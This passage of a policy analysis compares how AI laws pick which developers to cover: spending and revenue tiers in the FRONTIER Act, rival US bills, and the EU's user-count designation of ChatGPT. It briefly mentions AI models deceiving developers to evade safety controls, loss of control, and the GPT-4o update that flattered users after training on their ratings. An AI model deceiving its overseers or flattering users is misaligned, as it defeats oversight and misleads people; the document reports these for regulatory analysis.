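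Suppose one developer rents chips for research at $400 million a year. After three years it has spent $1.2 billion and is over the threshold. Another buys similar chips for $1.2 billion and, as is normal for equipment, spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, which show $240 million a year, or $720 million after three years. The second developer is exempt if the law counts the annual charge, but covered from the start if it counts the purchase price. The draft's word "expenditures" suggests the purchase price, though its reliance on GAAP could support either reading. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, avoids the problem by counting spending however a company's accounts treat it.

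Shared data centres cause another difficulty. If "predominantly" means more than half, a developer that divides its computing about evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI does, could shift a little computing from research to customers and remove the whole cost of a data centre from its research spending. A rule that divided the cost in proportion to use would be harder to exploit, though someone would have to check the proportions.

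Neither definition is clear about whether safety research counts. If it does, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to put off safety work. Much research makes models both safer and more useful, so if safety research is excluded, a developer could label this work as safety research to stay below the threshold. The European Commission faced a similar choice and left safety tests out of its compute count.

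The two versions also differ in how early they apply. The Carnegie wording includes planned spending, so the law could cover a company before it started an expensive project. However, outsiders can't easily check a private company's plans, and a board could delay approving a budget. Ball's draft counts only past spending, and a newly covered developer's framework isn't due until 120 days after its audited accounts first show spending above the threshold. A developer that passed $1 billion in January 2027 might not have audited accounts for that year until the end of March 2028. Its framework would be due in late July 2028, about 18 months after it passed the threshold. At the pace of recent AI development, it could have trained and replaced several models by then.

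### Dangerous models from smaller companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by another objection, that dangerous abilities could spread to companies that spend far less than the leaders. Bommasani and colleagues had made much the same point a month earlier, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer whose model was influential and potentially risky. Limiting the test to frontier AI research largely addresses their other worry, about industrial giants that are merely trying out AI, but not the one about small developers.

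Later critics have mostly focused on compute thresholds, but some of their evidence also applies to spending thresholds. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) describe Griffin, a Google DeepMind model design that performed about as well as standard designs after training on less than a sixth as much text. Savings like this reduce a developer's spending as well as its compute use. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also warn that compute thresholds may push developers towards particular kinds of model for no good reason. A spending threshold leaves developers free to choose their methods, though it gives those near the threshold a reason to spend less.

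In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and to update the definition regularly. The definition would then cover a cheap model with dangerous capabilities, whoever made it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a test could work yet, mainly because experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Even so, they would consider covering any developer whose model clearly showed certain highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators wrote the rule cautiously.

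Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they think it would still be necessary. The leading companies would continue to encounter new risks first, such as agents that deceive their developers in sophisticated ways, and society would still need to learn about those risks early. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms could build dangerous systems. If too many could, governments might have to restrict who may own or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and expect the most advanced models to be useful for this.

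In January 2026, Ball and Ramakrishnan were among the dozens of contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends auditing a developer's whole organisation, including its internal use of models. The paper treats spending, revenue and compute as imperfect proxies that are easier to administer than direct measures of capability. To cover specialised systems with dangerous skills, it suggests that a law could apply to any developer that meets at least one of several thresholds. One threshold could measure general capability and others particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The paper also suggests letting technically expert regulators quickly exempt developers covered by mistake.

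## The FRONTIER Act's three tiers and the rival federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, and revenue and AI spending together to decide how heavy their duties are. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin explains the use of spending in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He argues that tying coverage to large investments in AI research leaves smaller companies free to build technology instead of dealing with federal paperwork.

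### Who falls into each tier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in California, New York and Illinois. To move up a tier, a developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test.

| Tier | Revenue in 36 months | AI development spending in 36 months | Main duties added |
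|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A large developer therefore needs to average about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. The spending test usually decides which companies qualify at this level, because most companies that can spend $1 billion on AI take in far more than $50 million. The top tier requires yearly averages of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending, and a developer could fail either test.

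The FRONTIER Act has the same spending threshold for large developers as Ball's draft bill, $1 billion in 36 months, but it also has a revenue test, which Ball's draft did not. The well-funded firm without sales from the earlier examples could therefore spend $1 billion on AI and still not need a safety framework under the Act. Safe Superintelligence, Ball's example of a company that a spending test should cover, could also avoid the heavier duties for as long as it has no product.

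Such a firm might still have revenue under the bill, which does not define gross revenue. If interest counts, a firm with $1 billion in the bank at 4% would earn $40 million a year and pass the $50 million minimum in 15 months without selling anything.

### The monthly test

Developers would have to check their totals for the preceding 36 months on the first day of each month. The start-up used earlier to illustrate Ball's draft passes $1 billion in spending in November 2028. If it has also trained a large enough model and taken in more than $50 million, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 December. If the act has been law for at least a year by then, the start-up's safety framework would be due 90 days later, on 1 March 2029. Under Ball's draft, the framework would probably be due in late July, because the test has to wait for audited accounts.

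The monthly test is quicker, but it relies on figures that no auditor has yet checked. It also means that a company whose spending falls could be a large frontier developer one month and an ordinary one the next, since the bill sets no minimum stay in a tier.

Affiliates count towards both totals. Unlike Ball's draft, the bill has no 25% ownership rule, so a minority investor's spending counts only if the investor has control. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company just above a threshold might use it to argue that it falls below.

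### What counts as spending

The spending test covers money "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It applies however a company accounts for the cost, so buying chips has no accounting advantage over renting them.

The timing of spending still affects a developer's tier. Suppose a developer pays $1.2 billion for training chips in March 2027 and spends another $50 million a year on AI. It passes the spending threshold on 1 April 2027. On 1 April 2030 the purchase drops out of the 36-month period, leaving $150 million, and the developer falls back to the lowest tier even if the chips are still running. A competitor that rents similar chips for $400 million a year would take two and a half years to reach $1 billion but would then stay above it.

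The cost of running finished models for customers does not seem to count. If a developer splits a $1.6 billion data centre evenly between training and serving customers, the natural reading is that $800 million counts. Counting only the training share is fairer than the all-or-nothing rule in Ball's draft, but the bill gives no method for dividing shared costs.

The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any artificial intelligence, including systems such as a bank's fraud detector that Ball and Ramakrishnan would have left out. This makes little difference to a company that builds only chatbots. But a carmaker that has trained one model above 10^26 operations would also have to count its spending on self-driving software, and could become a large developer mainly because of AI that is far from the frontier.

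Security and evaluation count too, which largely settles the question of safety research that Ball's draft left open.

### An audit and an assessment

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Such incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A developer that never released its model would not have to publish a transparency report, but it would still have to report incidents.

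Penalties apply even in the lowest tier, unlike in California. They can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer with no revenue could therefore owe $30 million for reporting one incident a month late, though a court could impose less.

Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. They would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Each would register and pay a fee, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of registered companies. The list would show the public which companies acknowledge that they are large developers. The public will also have this information under the New York and Illinois laws.

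A large developer also has to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its framework. A very large developer must also have a federally licensed independent verification organisation assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. This organisation can see unredacted records, covers internal use as well as public releases, and reports at least every six months. It would be expected to recommend changes to a weak framework even if an auditor found that the company had followed it perfectly.

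The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three tiers counts users, but deployment reach could still affect the verifier's decision. A model that helps hundreds of millions of people has larger total benefits than an equally dangerous model with few users, so it could pass more easily. The benefits of wide use are also much easier to estimate than the chance of a disaster. A regulator worried that wide use creates dependence or spreads failures might instead want the standard to become stricter as a model gains users.

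A very large developer would not face this extra scrutiny until a year after the first capable verifier is licensed, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. The government must issue licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If the government took the full 180 days and then licensed a verifier immediately, the duty would begin about a year and a half after enactment. If no suitable verifier applied, very large developers would have the same duties as large ones.

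The bill's strongest power applies to all frontier developers, regardless of tier. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The well-funded firm without sales would be subject to these orders, although the government would have received little routine information about it beforehand. The orders would not cover a dangerous model below 10^26 operations, because it would not be a frontier model.

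### Thresholds that can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule and would apply only to later obligations.

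The aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must consider inflation, the cost of training, and improvements in chips and algorithms when setting each threshold. Some of these factors can justify raising a threshold. If prices double, for example, a $1 billion spending threshold will cover companies that do half as much research as before.

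Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary can only raise it, which would exempt developers that don't need to be covered. If models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became able to help someone build a biological weapon, Congress would have to change the law to lower the threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

An increase could also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27 and dangerous models then appeared just below it. Repealing the regulation would return the threshold to 10^26, but a developer could argue that this was a reduction, which the bill does not authorise. That uncertainty is a reason to raise thresholds in small steps.

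With two years between reviews, the compute threshold could become outdated. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, the first review could come as late as the start of 2029. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 operations rises from 24 to 81 in roughly that time. Not all of the extra models would bring heavier duties, because a developer would still need to meet the two money tests. The tiers therefore reduce the damage from an outdated threshold, but the government would still have to handle more transparency reports and incidents.

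### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft followed state law in defining a large frontier developer. The threshold was more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others.

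The draft also covered ordinary frontier developers only if they had more than $50 million in revenue. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that no state has this condition. A company with no sales could therefore have trained the largest model in the world without being covered. The July bill moved the minimum up a tier, so it applies only to large developers.

Four imaginary companies show what else changed. Each has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

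| Revenue last year | Revenue in 36 months | AI spending in 36 months | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.2 billion | Outside the law | Frontier developer |
| $100 million | $150 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
| $600 million | $900 million | $400 million | Large | Frontier developer |
| $2 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion | Large | Large |

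The middle two companies change places, as the one that spends heavily on AI but sells little moves up and the one with good sales and a modest research budget moves down. This is an improvement if the purpose is to prevent catastrophe, because a large research budget is a better sign than large sales that a company may be developing new and dangerous abilities. It also helps the kind of company a16z worried about, one that reaches $500 million in sales with a small staff. A private university with a hospital would probably benefit too, since patient fees would no longer be enough to make it a large developer.

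The fourth company stays in the same tier, but its duties become lighter. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft required a licensed verifier to audit every large developer twice a year. Safety groups supported the audits, but NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that aggressive audits could put trade secrets at risk. The July bill keeps licensed verifiers only for very large developers and gives the middle tier the simpler compliance audit. A company that has spent $12 billion on AI avoids the closest scrutiny because it has taken in only $4 billion, even though developers often spend heavily on a new generation of models before they earn anything from it.

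### The revised bill and the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this provision. The provision matters as much as the federal tiers for the third company in the table, which has $600 million in revenue. That company counts as large in all three states and needs a safety framework. If the federal law displaced those state duties, the company would have only the lightest federal duties.

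Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill turns the ban into a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. Published accounts mention no change to the three tiers, but this is only weak evidence that the tiers are the same, because Trahan had still not released the full text ten days after the summary.

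The revision would change which companies have heavy duties even if the tiers stayed the same. The third company would probably keep its state duties, while the second, with little revenue but $1.5 billion in AI spending, would have federal ones. A developer could need a safety framework if it met either the state revenue test or both federal tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that meeting one of several thresholds should be enough.

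A court could find it difficult to decide which law is more protective, because California's law is stricter for the third company and the federal bill is stricter for the second. The answer depends on whether the court compares the laws as a whole or company by company. Technology firms that wanted a single national rule would still have to follow several different rules.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

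### A shutdown bill with narrower coverage

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train, at American cloud prices, and a company offering such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

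The cost test resembles the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 and, like it, would weaken as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test is more precise than those in the state laws because it counts only money from the system itself, so a carmaker's car sales or Google's advertising revenue would not count.

That precision creates a problem with new models. A model released in March has no revenue from the previous year, however many people use it by April. If each model counts as a separate system, a developer that replaces its models every few months might never be covered. Counting a whole product such as ChatGPT as one system would largely solve this for established companies, but a new company's first product would still be exempt initially.

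The bill also covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but that attack began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so a similar one might meet neither condition. The FRONTIER Act has no general exception for testing and would probably require the developer to report such an attack as a loss of control.

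### Approval before release, and limits on growth

Two more proposals appeared around the start of December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced AI model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. They say the two proposals target advanced models and the companies that build them, but give no compute, revenue or spending threshold for either.

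The two still differ in the conduct they would cover. A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model would not affect a trading firm that keeps a powerful model for its own use. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal as well as external deployment, so it could cover that firm if the firm's model met the definition. The Act's liability rules would also make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months, during which several generations of models could appear.

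The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious such input. The government could then limit a developer's compute directly, as well as use it to decide whether the law covers that developer. For such limits, how much computing power a developer has and how it divides its chips between research and customers would matter more than the number of operations used for any one model.

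Where a law sets its compute threshold matters much more if covered developers need permission to release a model. By Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, lowering the American threshold to Europe's 10^25 operations would roughly triple the number of models above it and cover developers with much smaller budgets. Few of these developers would also have spent $1 billion on AI, so the FRONTIER Act's tiers would require most of them only to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A licensing law with the same threshold and no tiers would make them all wait for approval before releasing their models.

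## ChatGPT's designation in Europe by number of users

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sorts companies almost entirely by number of users, which is not a factor in any of the FRONTIER Act's tiers. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of training compute, revenue or research spending. Legislators wrote it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission applied the top tier to a chatbot, ChatGPT, for the first time.

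### The 45 million line

The top tier is open only to online platforms, which spread information that their users supply, and online search engines. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, each must publish, at least every six months, its average monthly number of "active recipients" in the EU over the previous six months. If the average is 45 million or more, the Commission designates the service as a very large online platform or very large online search engine.

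The threshold equals 10% of the EU's population, on the reasoning that a service with that much reach can do disproportionate harm. The Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5%, so it does not become outdated as technology advances, as a compute threshold does. The European Commission's November 2025 review, *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, described the threshold as "exclusively based on reach" and saw no reason to change it.

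The companies do the counting themselves. The Commission can ask how they arrived at a figure, and it can designate a service using other information, after giving the company ten working days to respond. Refusing to publish a number is therefore no protection. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, which must then:

- assess the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' mental and physical well-being, among others, every year and before launching any function likely to affect those risks critically;
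- take reasonable measures to reduce them;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- give approved outside researchers access to data;
- keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows.

Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. Companies in the top tier also pay the Commission a yearly fee that rises with the number of users, so even a service far above the threshold saves money by reporting fewer users.

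The Commission ends a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the duties last another four months after that. A service that falls below the threshold would therefore keep its duties for at least 16 months, whereas a developer could leave one of the FRONTIER Act's tiers in a single month. By November 2025, the Commission had made 25 designations and ended one.

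Averaging over six months also delays designation. A new service with 60 million users in each of its first two months would report an average of 20 million if the four months before its launch counted as zero. The Commission can ask fast-growing services for more frequent reports, but the average would still lag behind their current number of users.

### How a chatbot became a search engine

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, and its European count covers only people who use that feature. The first figure was 11.2 million. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. The figure rose to 120.4 million six months later and, according to Search Engine Journal, to about 159.1 million by the time of the designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*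 now gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, which is more than four times the threshold and equivalent to about two in five people in the EU.

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million users in October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later. The online shop Shein was designated only two months after it reported 108 million users in February 2024. ChatGPT took longer because the Commission first had to decide what kind of service it was, whereas it had no doubt that Shein was a marketplace.

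The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format". A chatbot that searches the web and answers in its own words fits that definition reasonably well. The Commission, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine under the DSA" because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer prompts. A recital in the AI Act had already supported this reading by describing chatbots that search the web and combine what they find into one answer.

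Some legal scholars had doubted that the DSA could cover chatbots. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, discuss a 2023 argument by Hacker and colleagues that a language model does not host its users' information because the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users supply prompts, which ChatGPT stores so that a conversation can continue, and custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that paying users set up and can publish for others. They would classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists it only as a search engine.

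That choice leaves it unclear whether the DSA's duties cover ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. The Commission also seems inclined to look beyond search. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so nobody has yet tested how far the duties extend.

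A chatbot that never searched the web would be harder to cover. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it should still count as a search engine, because a model's parameters store knowledge from the web much as an index does. This stretches the definition a long way, since a model that answers from its parameters isn't searching any website, and the DSA's definition of an active recipient refers to indexed information. If courts rejected their argument, a company could take a very popular companion chatbot out of the top tier by switching off its web access, although its effect on lonely or suggestible users would be the same.

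### What the figure leaves out

The search users may be a large share of ChatGPT's European users, though Vermeulen and Lemoine call them "only a slice". Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If every query had that chance independently, someone who sent ten in a month would have a 99.8% chance of triggering at least one search, and the count would include nearly all regular users. Real habits are less even, because a person who uses ChatGPT only to polish emails may never trigger a search. OpenAI's page gives no European total for ChatGPT as a whole, so outsiders can't tell how many such people there are.

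Lorente and Gardhouse would count all of ChatGPT's users, because the chatbot determines automatically when to search and users may not know which kind of answer they will get. The choice no longer matters for ChatGPT, which is far above the threshold even when only search users are counted, but it could matter for a smaller assistant. One with 60 million European users, of whom 40 million used search in a typical month, would be in the top tier only if all its users were counted.

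The user count also excludes people who reach OpenAI's models through other companies' products. The DSA counts the recipients of each service separately, so a customer who talks to a bank's assistant is not counted as a ChatGPT user, even if the assistant runs on the same model.

Automated agents make the count even less informative. Companies are allowed to exclude bots if this requires no extra tracking, which is sensible for software that copies web pages in bulk. But someone who has ten agents searching all day counts as one user, just like someone who looks up one train time a month. As agents do more of people's reading and buying, the number of users will become a worse measure of how much work passes through a service.

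Under the DSA, companies count people who use a service without an account and, where possible, count a person with several devices only once. They are not required to track individuals, however, so someone who uses a phone and a laptop without signing in may be counted twice. In a 2023 statement preserved in husovec.eu's *DSA MAU Second Disclosure Aug2023* (2023), the shopping site AliExpress said it would fall below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users if it counted only those who logged in. The AI Act's criterion of 10,000 registered business users and Ball's 25-million-user test, which relies on authenticated sessions, both use this narrower kind of count.

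The Commission has the power to prescribe a counting method. Its 2023 guidance, which Radel-Cormann (2023) summarises in *European Commission provides non-binding guidance*, answers companies' questions but is not binding.

### Other assistants near the line

ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to enter the top tier on its own, but several others were already in it as parts of larger services. Google's AI summaries appear in Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023. Microsoft Bing, also a designated search engine, offers a fully generative mode called Copilot Search. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social network X. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

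| Service | Average monthly users in the EU | Six months ending | Designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | 185.6 million | September 2026 | Yes |
| Bing | About 155 million | December 2025 | Yes |
| DuckDuckGo's search engine | 22.2 million | June 2026 | No |
| Duck.ai | 0.6 million | June 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's services | "Well below" 45 million | October 2025 | No |

The figure for Bing comes from Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information* and covers everyone who uses the search engine, so it doesn't show how many use the AI features. A chatbot inside a designated service falls within the yearly risk assessment however few people use it, while an independent rival with 40 million users would be exempt.

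Anthropic gives no number and says only that it is well below the threshold of 45 million users. A regulator can learn little from this about Anthropic's current reach, because user counts can rise quickly. ChatGPT search nearly tripled its count in six months during 2025, and a service with 20 million users that grew at the same rate would pass 45 million before its next report was due. Reach and computing power can also differ widely. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet the EU treated it as a minor service under this test.

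Duck.ai is a chat service from the search company DuckDuckGo that gives people access to other developers' models. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* puts the margin of error for its estimate of Duck.ai's users at 618,000, slightly more than the estimate itself. The company's figure for its search engine is more precise, with a margin of 1.6 million, or about 7%. Both services are so far below the threshold that neither margin matters. But the game platform Roblox, which entered the top tier on the same day as ChatGPT, reported 46.6 million users. A 7% margin on that figure would give a range of about 43 to 50 million, which is too wide to show whether Roblox was above the threshold.

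### User counts in California, South Korea and China

Laws elsewhere use much lower user thresholds, mostly for narrower duties. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers companies that produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree sets the user thresholds. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbot services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally.

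| Law | What it counts | Threshold | Duty attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | 45 million | Risk assessment, mitigation, yearly audit |
| California AI Transparency Act | Monthly visitors or users | Over 1 million | Free detection tool and labels for AI-made images, video and audio |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | Average daily users in South Korea | 1 million | Foreign companies must appoint a local representative |
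| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Registered users, or monthly active users | 1 million, or 100,000 | Security assessment, reported to the provincial regulator |

California's test requires the system to be publicly accessible in the state but does not clearly require the million users to be Californians. Read literally, it would cover a service with 1.1 million users, nearly all in Brazil, if people in California could open it. The company's main duties are to offer a free tool that recognises its own output, to let users add a visible label, and to put a hidden label in the file. An amendment in October 2025 postponed these duties to August 2026. The act doesn't apply to text.

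The act partly closes the gap the DSA leaves for other companies' products. A covered company that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the hidden labels working, and must withdraw the licence if it learns that the licensee has disabled them. Whether a developer is covered depends on its user count, but the labelling duty extends to licensees' products, whose users are not included in that count.

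South Korea's threshold of a million users is higher than it looks because it counts daily users, measured over the last three months of the previous year. If the typical user opened an assistant on six days a month, a million users a day would mean about five million a month, or roughly a tenth of the population. A foreign company must appoint a representative if it meets this threshold, if its total revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $700 million), or if its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won. The representative gives regulators a contact inside the country, which is a light burden for a company of that size. The act's safety duties depend on training compute instead.

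The Chinese draft has the lowest threshold of the four, at 100,000 monthly users. It also requires an assessment when a company launches a human-like service, so the user threshold adds a second check once the service has attracted users. A low threshold suits companion chatbots for the same reason that Ball's draft bill covers children's chatbots of any size.

### Harm from a model that was merely too agreeable

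An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, caused the clearest example so far of a problem that grew with reach and had little to do with capability. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It made the chatbot flatter its users by praising poor ideas, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that please them, and the ratings weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test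 for flattery, and the company released the update.

The update mattered because ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, even though the change did not make GPT-4o better at designing weapons or attacking computers. If the flattery had pushed one user in 10,000 towards a harmful decision, such as stopping a medicine, it would have affected 50,000 people. The same model in a product with 5,000 users would probably have harmed nobody.

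GPT-4o would fall on the same side of a compute threshold before and after the change. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to test for flattery either, because the law concerns catastrophes. The DSA's list of risks does include serious harm to users' mental well-being, but the latest European count at the time covered only ChatGPT's search feature and came to 41.3 million users, 3.7 million short of the DSA's 45 million threshold. ChatGPT as a whole had 500 million users worldwide, and would have reached that threshold if 9% of them lived in the EU. Counting only search kept ChatGPT out of the DSA's top tier, even though the flattery occurred in conversations, which the count left out.

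Designation still might not have prevented the release. The DSA requires a new risk assessment before a company launches a function with a critical impact on risk, but OpenAI could have argued that a change of tone did not qualify. A yearly audit would also have been too slow to catch an update that lasted a few days. Designation would probably have been more useful if an earlier risk assessment had led OpenAI to add a flattery test to its release checks.

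### Many institutions relying on one model

A widely used model can also harm people who never use it, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it. The danger grows when many employers use the same model, because it may make the same error about an applicant at each of them.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of the same group of applicants. If they judge independently, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model with the same instructions, half of the applicants are. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so no employer would notice the problem from its own records.

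Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that this can hurt employers too. In their model, firms choose between a shared algorithm and their own independent judgement. Even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each firm considered alone, the firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt it. A good candidate whom one firm overlooks has a chance at another only if it judges differently.

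The evidence suggests that using models from different developers only partly solves the problem. For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of matching résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

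A test question is easier to score than a hiring decision, and employers can give their models different instructions, so 60% is not an estimate of how often real employers would wrongly reject the same applicant. The finding still weakens the case for measuring this danger one developer at a time. Five developers with 40 million users each would all fall below Europe's threshold, yet their best models could make many of the same mistakes.

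## How bank regulators score systemic importance

A regulator can't tell from a count of users how much would stop working if a developer's models failed, or how quickly its customers could switch to a rival. Bank regulators have measured the equivalent for banks since the 2008 financial crisis. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks in general terms, but the bank rules contain an exact scoring method. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, developed it to identify "global systemically important banks", whose failure could damage economies around the world.

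### From market share to extra capital

The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, has five categories, each worth 20% of the score. Together they contain 13 indicators.

| Category | What banks report | Why it matters if the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised | Other banks can't quickly take over its business |
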